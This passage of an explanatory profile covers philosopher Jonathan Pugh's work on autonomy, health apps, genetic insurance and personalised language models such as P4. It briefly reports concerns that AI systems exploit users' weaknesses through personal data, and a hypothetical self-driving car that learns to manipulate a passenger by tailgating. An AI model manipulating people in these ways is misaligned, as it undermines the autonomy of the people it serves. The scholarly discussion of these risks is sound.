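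He also asks whether consent can serve this purpose if, as May claims, brain interventions can be transformative. In philosophy, a transformative experience is one that you can't fully understand until you have had it, and that may change what you care about. This is a problem for any theory on which consent depends on understanding, including Pugh's. In his book, he requires patients to know what is material to their decision, but here it might be impossible to tell them the most important fact.

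The commentary also contrasts autonomy in medicine with responsibility in criminal justice. The 2018 paper had treated the two as roughly the same for convenience, while noting important differences. Pugh now wants ethicists to pay more attention to the setting in which they use such concepts.

### Three arguments for health apps

On 26 November 2020 Pugh spoke about whether AI threatens human autonomy at the *Ethics in AI Seminar* of Oxford's then-new Institute for Ethics in AI. The philosopher Peter Millican chaired the discussion. Pugh chose health apps and wearable trackers as his example because they lie between AI ethics and his own field, medical ethics. Early versions mostly recorded what users did, but developers were starting to add AI that made personal recommendations.

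His general answer was that the same system can strengthen one part of a person's autonomy and weaken another. He then gave three arguments in favour of the apps, each with a reservation.

He began with understanding, because people generally decide more autonomously when they know their options. A tracker shows users their activity and heart rate, which can help them plan their exercise. The readings have to be accurate, though, and Pugh acknowledged that those from consumer devices often aren't. When Millican asked whether more accurate information would always help, Pugh said no. An app can collect far more data than anyone can take in, so someone has to choose what to show, and that choice involves value judgements. How the information is presented also affects what people do with it, as doctors know from describing the risks of surgery.

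Pugh's next argument was about practical autonomy. Many people want to exercise regularly but find it unpleasant and give up. Apps try to keep them going with rewards such as badges, and one diabetes app turns the disease into a monster that users tame through healthy behaviour. Pugh recognised that these methods might be manipulative, but thought we should also ask how much the manipulation matters for autonomy overall.

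Suppose a woman buys a tracker because she wants to be fit enough to go hiking when she retires. One evening she is tired and would rather read. The tracker shows she is 800 steps short of a badge, and she goes for a walk. If she went only because of the badge, and doesn't think badges are worth caring about, her decision that evening wasn't very autonomous. But the walk brought her closer to a goal she had set herself. If this happens on many evenings, she may end up with more control over her life as a whole. On Pugh's view, the gain in global autonomy could outweigh the loss of local autonomy.

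This works only if the goal is really hers. If the company designed the badge to keep her using its product, the prompt may serve the company's goal instead. She also differs from the man with Parkinson's disease, who knew what he was giving up and agreed to it. Most people who buy a tracker have never been asked whether they want it to manipulate them. An app could ask them during setup, which would make the two cases much more alike.

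The last argument was about responsibility. Parents help children become autonomous by gradually giving them more decisions to make, and apps might do something similar for patients. This would be a real shift, because doctors have largely been responsible for making sure that patients can decide for themselves. Pugh noted that some patients don't want the extra responsibility, because others may then hold them accountable for the results.

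### Morley's objections

Jessica Morley, who had co-written the NHS code of conduct for data-driven technologies, spoke next and was much more sceptical. She said British health policy had promised for years that data would "empower" patients but had not explained how.

One problem is the standard an app measures its users against. Any definition of a healthy weight or diet involves values, and users rarely know who chose the definition. The popular target of 10,000 steps a day has little scientific basis. Medical data also comes disproportionately from people who use health services more, so a standard based on it may not suit everyone else.

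Morley also worried that apps could make users feel guilty. An app can always prompt users to do a little more, so they never quite count as healthy. If they don't improve, they may blame themselves, even when the real obstacle is outside their control, such as having no childcare while they exercise or no affordable fresh food in the local shops.

She also didn't think that most users give informed consent. There were more than 300,000 health apps, few had good evidence behind them, and many warned only in the small print that they weren't medical devices. Patients normally accept a treatment's risks based on trials, but app users usually have no trials to rely on. They may not even be able to find out who made the app, so they would have nobody to report it to if it harmed them.

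Morley blamed part of this on a narrow, procedural idea of autonomy concerned only with the decision. Pugh's theory is also procedural, but broader. His book requires a fair chance of success in acting on a decision as well, so the parent who can't leave the house lacks practical autonomy on his account too. He can accept this objection without changing his theory, but it weakens his case for the apps.

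Pugh agreed in his reply that health apps need regulation. But he said some standards are much better supported than the 10,000-step target, such as the NHS recommendation of 150 minutes of exercise a week. Family doctors have to rely on what patients say about their exercise, and patients probably exaggerate. An accurate tracker could give the doctor better information and recommend exercise where the health service now offers little. He thought asking patients to monitor a few things was reasonable in an overstretched system, and didn't have to mean blaming them for their health.

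This answers the concern about standards well, at least for exercise. It addresses guilt less well, and it doesn't address the parent with no childcare. It also describes a tested device used alongside a doctor, whereas Morley was mostly talking about the apps people download. She did say apps could be useful, and she wanted policymakers to hold their developers to the same standards as medical device makers.

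### Manipulation and privacy

Millican asked whether AI raises new questions about manipulation. Pugh said that in some ways it doesn't, because AI systems exploit the same flaws in our decision-making that advertisers have known about for years. But he thought the threat was greater, because the influence is more pervasive and likely to be more effective when a system can target each person individually.

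Pugh thinks AI ties privacy to autonomy because the targeting depends on personal data. Medical ethicists have usually treated the two as separate values, except when asking patients to consent to the use of their information. With AI, a company can invade someone's privacy to learn their weaknesses, then use those weaknesses to influence them. Pugh credited much of this argument to *Privacy Is Power*, a book by his Oxford colleague Carissa Véliz. In the tracker example, the data that shows when the woman is likely to skip her walk could also show when she is most likely to buy something.

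If he is right, privacy rules protect people's decisions as well as their secrets. They won't be enough by themselves, since people can willingly share their data and still be manipulated with it. Pugh accepted that the two values may remain distinct in theory.

Carina Prunkl, who had spoken first at the seminar, later published a more detailed framework. She separates authenticity (whether people's values and motives are their own) from agency (whether they can act on their choices and have real options). She notes that this loosely resembles Pugh's division between deciding and acting. Prunkl also asks whether people are using an AI system to manipulate or the system has found a manipulative strategy that nobody intended. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car learns to follow another car closely because this stops the nervous passenger in front from braking.

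Pugh's comparison with advertisers fits deliberate manipulation better than the car example, where nobody chose the tactic. Regulating how people use AI won't prevent such cases unless developers also make the systems safer. But his distinction between local and global autonomy adds to Prunkl's framework by letting us ask whether an influence that weakens one decision might still help with a longer plan.

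At the time of the seminar, Pugh was also studying how far AI ethics should use traditional ideas of moral status, meaning how much a being matters morally for its own sake. He returned to this briefly in his Reuben College interview, asking whether AI systems could become agents with meaningful values comparable to ours, but he didn't give his own answer.

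## What has he done on predictive AI, and on personalised language models?

Pugh's main current work on AI is about insurance. From September 2025 to August 2028 he is leading a project on how insurers should use technologies that predict what will happen to their customers. These include AI, digital health tools and genetic tests, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Predictive Technologies, Ethics, and the Future of Insurance*. The project covers life insurance, critical illness cover and income protection, which pays people who are too ill to work. More precise predictions might help customers find policies that suit them, but could also make cover unaffordable for people at high risk.

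One strand of the project deals with privacy, consent and data, and the other with fairness, discrimination and solidarity. Pugh plans to hold workshops with the people affected to help shape the research questions. The Institute is funding the project through a new award scheme, which supported three projects in its first round, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). The Institute has also hired two research fellows in the "Ethics of Predictive Technologies". One is a philosopher and lawyer, and the other used to work on AI and healthcare at the Dutch health ministry. Their job title suggests they work with Pugh.

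The only output on the project's page so far is a paper that Pugh published in 2021, four years before the project began.

He had also written about prediction in the 2017 paper on tools for estimating a person's risk of violence. He and his co-authors complained that there was little reliable and unbiased data on the tools' accuracy. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, they wanted better data partly to stop courts and psychiatrists relying too heavily on the scores, and partly to protect people from discrimination. Insurers have their own reason to check their predictions, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but a customer wrongly rated as high-risk may never find out.

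### Genetic tests and justice

The 2021 paper is about predictive genetic tests, which estimate a person's chance of developing a disease later in life. Some countries forbid insurers to use the results, while the UK only limits their use through a voluntary code. Under the code, the only predictive result insurers can ask for is from a test for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. The UK government's *Code on genetic testing and insurance 3 year review 2025* (2025) reports that insurers have not applied to include any other condition in over 20 years.

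In *Genetic information, insurance, and a pluralistic approach to justice* (2021), Pugh argues against judging the code by the standards of a theory of justice, as its critics often do. He says that these theories are all contestable, and that many of them would require enormous changes to insurance in general. For example, if it is unfair to charge people more for bad genes, it may be equally unfair to charge them more for an illness they did nothing to cause. He also complains that the critics don't engage properly with the idea of justice behind the existing system.

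Pugh proposes that policymakers should instead balance three principles: equity, equal access and need. Equity reflects the broadly libertarian thinking already implicit in the UK code. In insurance, it usually means that people should pay in proportion to their risk. Equal access reflects an egalitarian concern about people who can't get cover on the same terms as others. Need is about whether people have enough, however well others are doing. He argues that balancing these principles supports the spirit of the UK approach, though not necessarily every detail.

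### An invented example

Suppose an insurer covers 100 people for £100,000 each. Ninety have a 1 per cent risk of claiming, and ten have a gene that raises their risk to 10 per cent. On average, the insurer will pay out £90,000 to the larger group and £100,000 to the smaller one. Ignoring costs and profit, if everyone paid the same premium, it would be £1,900 each. If everyone paid for their own risk, the ninety would pay £1,000 each and the ten would pay £10,000 each.

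Personalised premiums are more equitable, because under a shared premium each low-risk customer pays £900 more than their own risk costs and each high-risk customer pays £8,100 less. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* calls this kind of transfer a cross-subsidy from people at lower risk to people at higher risk, and policymakers have to decide who ought to bear the cost.

Equal access favours the shared premium, because the ten people didn't choose their genes and many of them couldn't afford £10,000. Need also favours it, at least if the policy would keep a family in its home, but need matters much less when a rich person wants several million pounds of cover.

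The shared premium can also become unsustainable. If customers know their test results and the insurer doesn't, the ten have a strong reason to buy insurance, while some of the ninety may decide that £1,900 is too much. If half of the ninety leave, the premium has to rise to about £2,640, which gives the rest of the ninety more reason to leave. Insurers call this adverse selection.

Letting customers choose whether to share their results doesn't solve the problem. Low-risk customers can save £900 by sharing, so most of them probably will, and the insurer can then guess that anyone who refuses is high-risk. The ten can therefore end up paying £10,000 even if they keep their results private. Some people may avoid the test altogether, even if it could help them prevent an illness. The University of Auckland's *The insurance penalties for taking life-saving genetic tests* (2026) raises this concern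 about New Zealand, where the health system encourages early detection but the insurance rules may discourage it.

Under the UK code, the insurer couldn't ask for any genetic test results for a £100,000 policy. The ten would pay the same as everyone else unless something other than a test revealed their risk. This rule fits Pugh's principles fairly well, since need is usually greatest for modest policies and adverse selection costs insurers most on large ones.

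### Objections to the paper

In *Genetic Information, Discrimination, Philosophical Pluralism and Politics*, Søren Holm argues that Pugh sets too high a standard for the case for reform. Pugh accepts that a more radical argument, from the political philosopher Martin O'Neill, has considerable support from different theories of justice, but says that this support "is not total". Holm points out that no social policy could satisfy all the theories Pugh considers, because they include libertarianism and strict egalitarianism, which disagree even about whether taxation is theft.

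Holm also asks whether Pugh's conclusion depends on philosophy or on British politics. Pugh doubts that philosophical arguments would persuade policymakers to adopt the more radical approach, but he notes in his paper that many countries have gone further than the UK. Canada passed a law against genetic discrimination in 2017, and Australia's ban on life insurers using predictive results against customers was due to begin in October 2026, according to the University of Auckland. Holm is right to press this, because what British officials will accept is poor evidence of what justice requires.

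Holm's objection about need is harder for Pugh to answer. British sick pay and benefits are low, so self-employed and low-paid workers may have to buy insurance to protect their families from poverty. Pugh's own principle of need therefore seems to justify tighter limits on insurers in the UK than in countries with more generous benefits. Holm thinks it should also lead Pugh to rely more on John Rawls's theory of justice and less on libertarianism.

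O'Neill (2021) also replied to Pugh, in *Genetic information, social justice, and risk-sharing institutions*. He argues that when little genetic information is available, private insurance often produces broadly just results by accident, and that giving insurers more access would threaten this. In the invented example, a shared premium is easy to maintain as long as nobody can tell the ten from the ninety.

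Pugh later told his critics he had argued only that justice doesn't clearly rule out every use of genetic results. He said there might still be strong reasons for a ban, such as privacy.

AI makes O'Neill's argument more pressing, because an insurer might be able to identify many of the ten from fitness trackers or medical records without seeing a genetic test. A code about genetic tests doesn't settle whether insurers may do this. Pugh has suggested that egalitarian arguments could justify some special treatment for genetic information. But the same arguments seem to apply to any risk that people can't control, however the insurer discovers it. If so, he will need to either extend the limits to other predictions or explain why genes are different.

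### Language models trained on one person

Some of Pugh's closest colleagues have worked on language models that imitate a person's writing or predict what they would choose. Pugh is not an author of AUTOGEN or of the two papers on medical decisions described below.

*AUTOGEN* (2023), by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp, Savulescu, Møller and Vynn, describes how they further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on published work by Mann, Earp and Savulescu. They made one model for each of the three and a fourth from all three authors' writings, then used the models to draft sections of real and hypothetical papers. The drafts varied more in quality than those from ordinary GPT-3, but many were better in style and overall quality. The authors thought the models were more useful for prose than for ideas.

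GPT-3 is long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The questions about ownership are still relevant, especially when the training data includes papers with several authors. If any of Savulescu's joint papers with Pugh were in the training data, the Savulescu model was trained partly on Pugh's prose.

The same researchers' work on medical decisions is much closer to Pugh's subject. When patients lose capacity, relatives often have to work out what the patient would have wanted. They frequently guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of demographically similar people. Critics objected that even accurate predictions wouldn't respect the patient's autonomy, because they would rely on other people's preferences.

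*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by a group including Earp, Porsdam Mann and Savulescu, was a response to this objection. The proposed predictor, known as P4, would be a language model trained on the patient's own data, which could include earlier treatment decisions, emails, health records and interviews. The proposal attracted a lot of criticism, including a paper by two students from the Oxford master's course that Pugh helped to run, who argued that human decision-makers would still be necessary.

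In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to all the published criticisms they knew of. Their co-authors were Tessa van Veenendaal, Jemima Allen, Sabine Salloch, Karin Jongsma, Matthias Braun, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Savulescu, Wendler and Rid.

Starke and Jox raise the main objection about autonomy. They argue that respecting patients requires understanding the personal reasoning behind their preferences, and that this understanding comes from knowing them well. A language model might predict the right choice without that understanding.

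Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know what people want even if we don't know why. Suppose a grandfather wouldn't want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of a full recovery. Doctors who know this can respect his wishes without knowing his reasons. P4 could also suggest reasons for people to check. It might find an old email from the patient saying he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. The email would be useful evidence if it were real, but language models can give convincing reasons that had little to do with their answer, so families would need to see the email itself.

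The evidence on accuracy is promising but limited. Starke and Jox have since helped to build a prototype, using somewhat different methods. Its mean accuracy reached up to 70.6 per cent, at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. Earp and colleagues also cite researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind who used interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as closely as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the simulations were less accurate than that, because people are not perfectly consistent themselves. The survey answers, such as opinions about government spending, may also be easier to predict than wishes about dying.

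Another critic, Schwan, asks whether P4 should predict what patients would actually choose or what would best fit their values. Earp and colleagues favour the second. They don't think doctors should withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient merely because a fear of needles would have made him refuse them. This is reasonable, but it makes P4 harder to test. Researchers usually compare predictions with what competent people say they would choose in imaginary situations, and those choices can reflect the same fears that P4 is supposed to ignore.

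Pugh doesn't appear to have written about P4. One can still apply the conditions in his book to it, though he might not agree with the results. An unconscious patient isn't making a decision, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't be an autonomous decision. But if she had agreed in advance to let doctors rely on P4, she would have decided how to choose her treatment. For that decision to be autonomous, she would need the information relevant to it, probably including how often P4 is wrong. Without her agreement, P4 would only provide evidence about her values.

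The book also gives some support to predicting values instead of choices. Anna, who refused a blood transfusion because of a false belief about HIV, might well have refused again, and a model that predicted her choice would repeat her mistake. However, somebody would have to decide which predicted choices were mistakes, and that is open to the same charge of paternalism as Pugh's account of capacity.

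### Does personalised influence work better?

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on Pugh's 2020 claim that AI's influence is more pervasive than advertising's and likely to be more effective when personalised. They work at Google DeepMind, which makes language models.

They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a chatbot with no personal information about them. A second group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a description based on a long questionnaire. Participants in both personalised groups noticed the difference.

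Personalisation had less effect than one might expect. As the days went on, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, at about the same rate in all three groups. They also became more willing to take its advice. After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to do so than the control group, though the gap later narrowed. The reason is unclear. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive when the chatbot seemed to know them. This can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot that relied on earlier conversations had none to draw on that day. They note that their instructions to the personalised chatbots may be responsible.

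At the end of the study, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did, but people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted more of the plausible ones. This is the study's best support for Pugh's claim that personalisation makes influence more effective, though the difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis. The same group may also have revealed a little more about themselves, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate.

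The study fits the other part of Pugh's claim better, since repeated use seemed to matter more than personalisation. The control group and the group with remembered conversations also became less comfortable asking other humans for advice. The group whose chatbot relied on the questionnaire didn't show this decline for friends or experts. But every participant used a chatbot, so some of the changes over time could have another cause, such as getting used to the daily questions.

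None of the chatbots was trying to manipulate anyone, whereas Pugh was worried about systems that learn people's weaknesses and exploit them. Akbulut and colleagues gave their models information that participants had shared and told them not to speculate beyond it. They didn't test any model trained on a person's data, as P4 would be.

Earlier experiments on persuasion had mixed results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation had a small effect on political persuasion compared with factors such as model size and training. Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones, and could affect how much people were willing to pay. Pugh may therefore be right about some uses of personalisation, such as marketing, even if it makes little difference in ordinary conversations.

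### AI systems with values of their own

Pugh has said very little about whether AI systems could have values. He raised the question in his Reuben College interview as an example of a subject that people from different disciplines could discuss at the college. In the same answer he called climate change arguably the most pressing practical ethical challenge.

He doesn't seem to have published anything on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), superintelligence or catastrophic risks from AI. Thirty works listed under his name on PhilPeople include nothing on these subjects. The one with "misaligned" in its title is about patients' hopes for their treatment.
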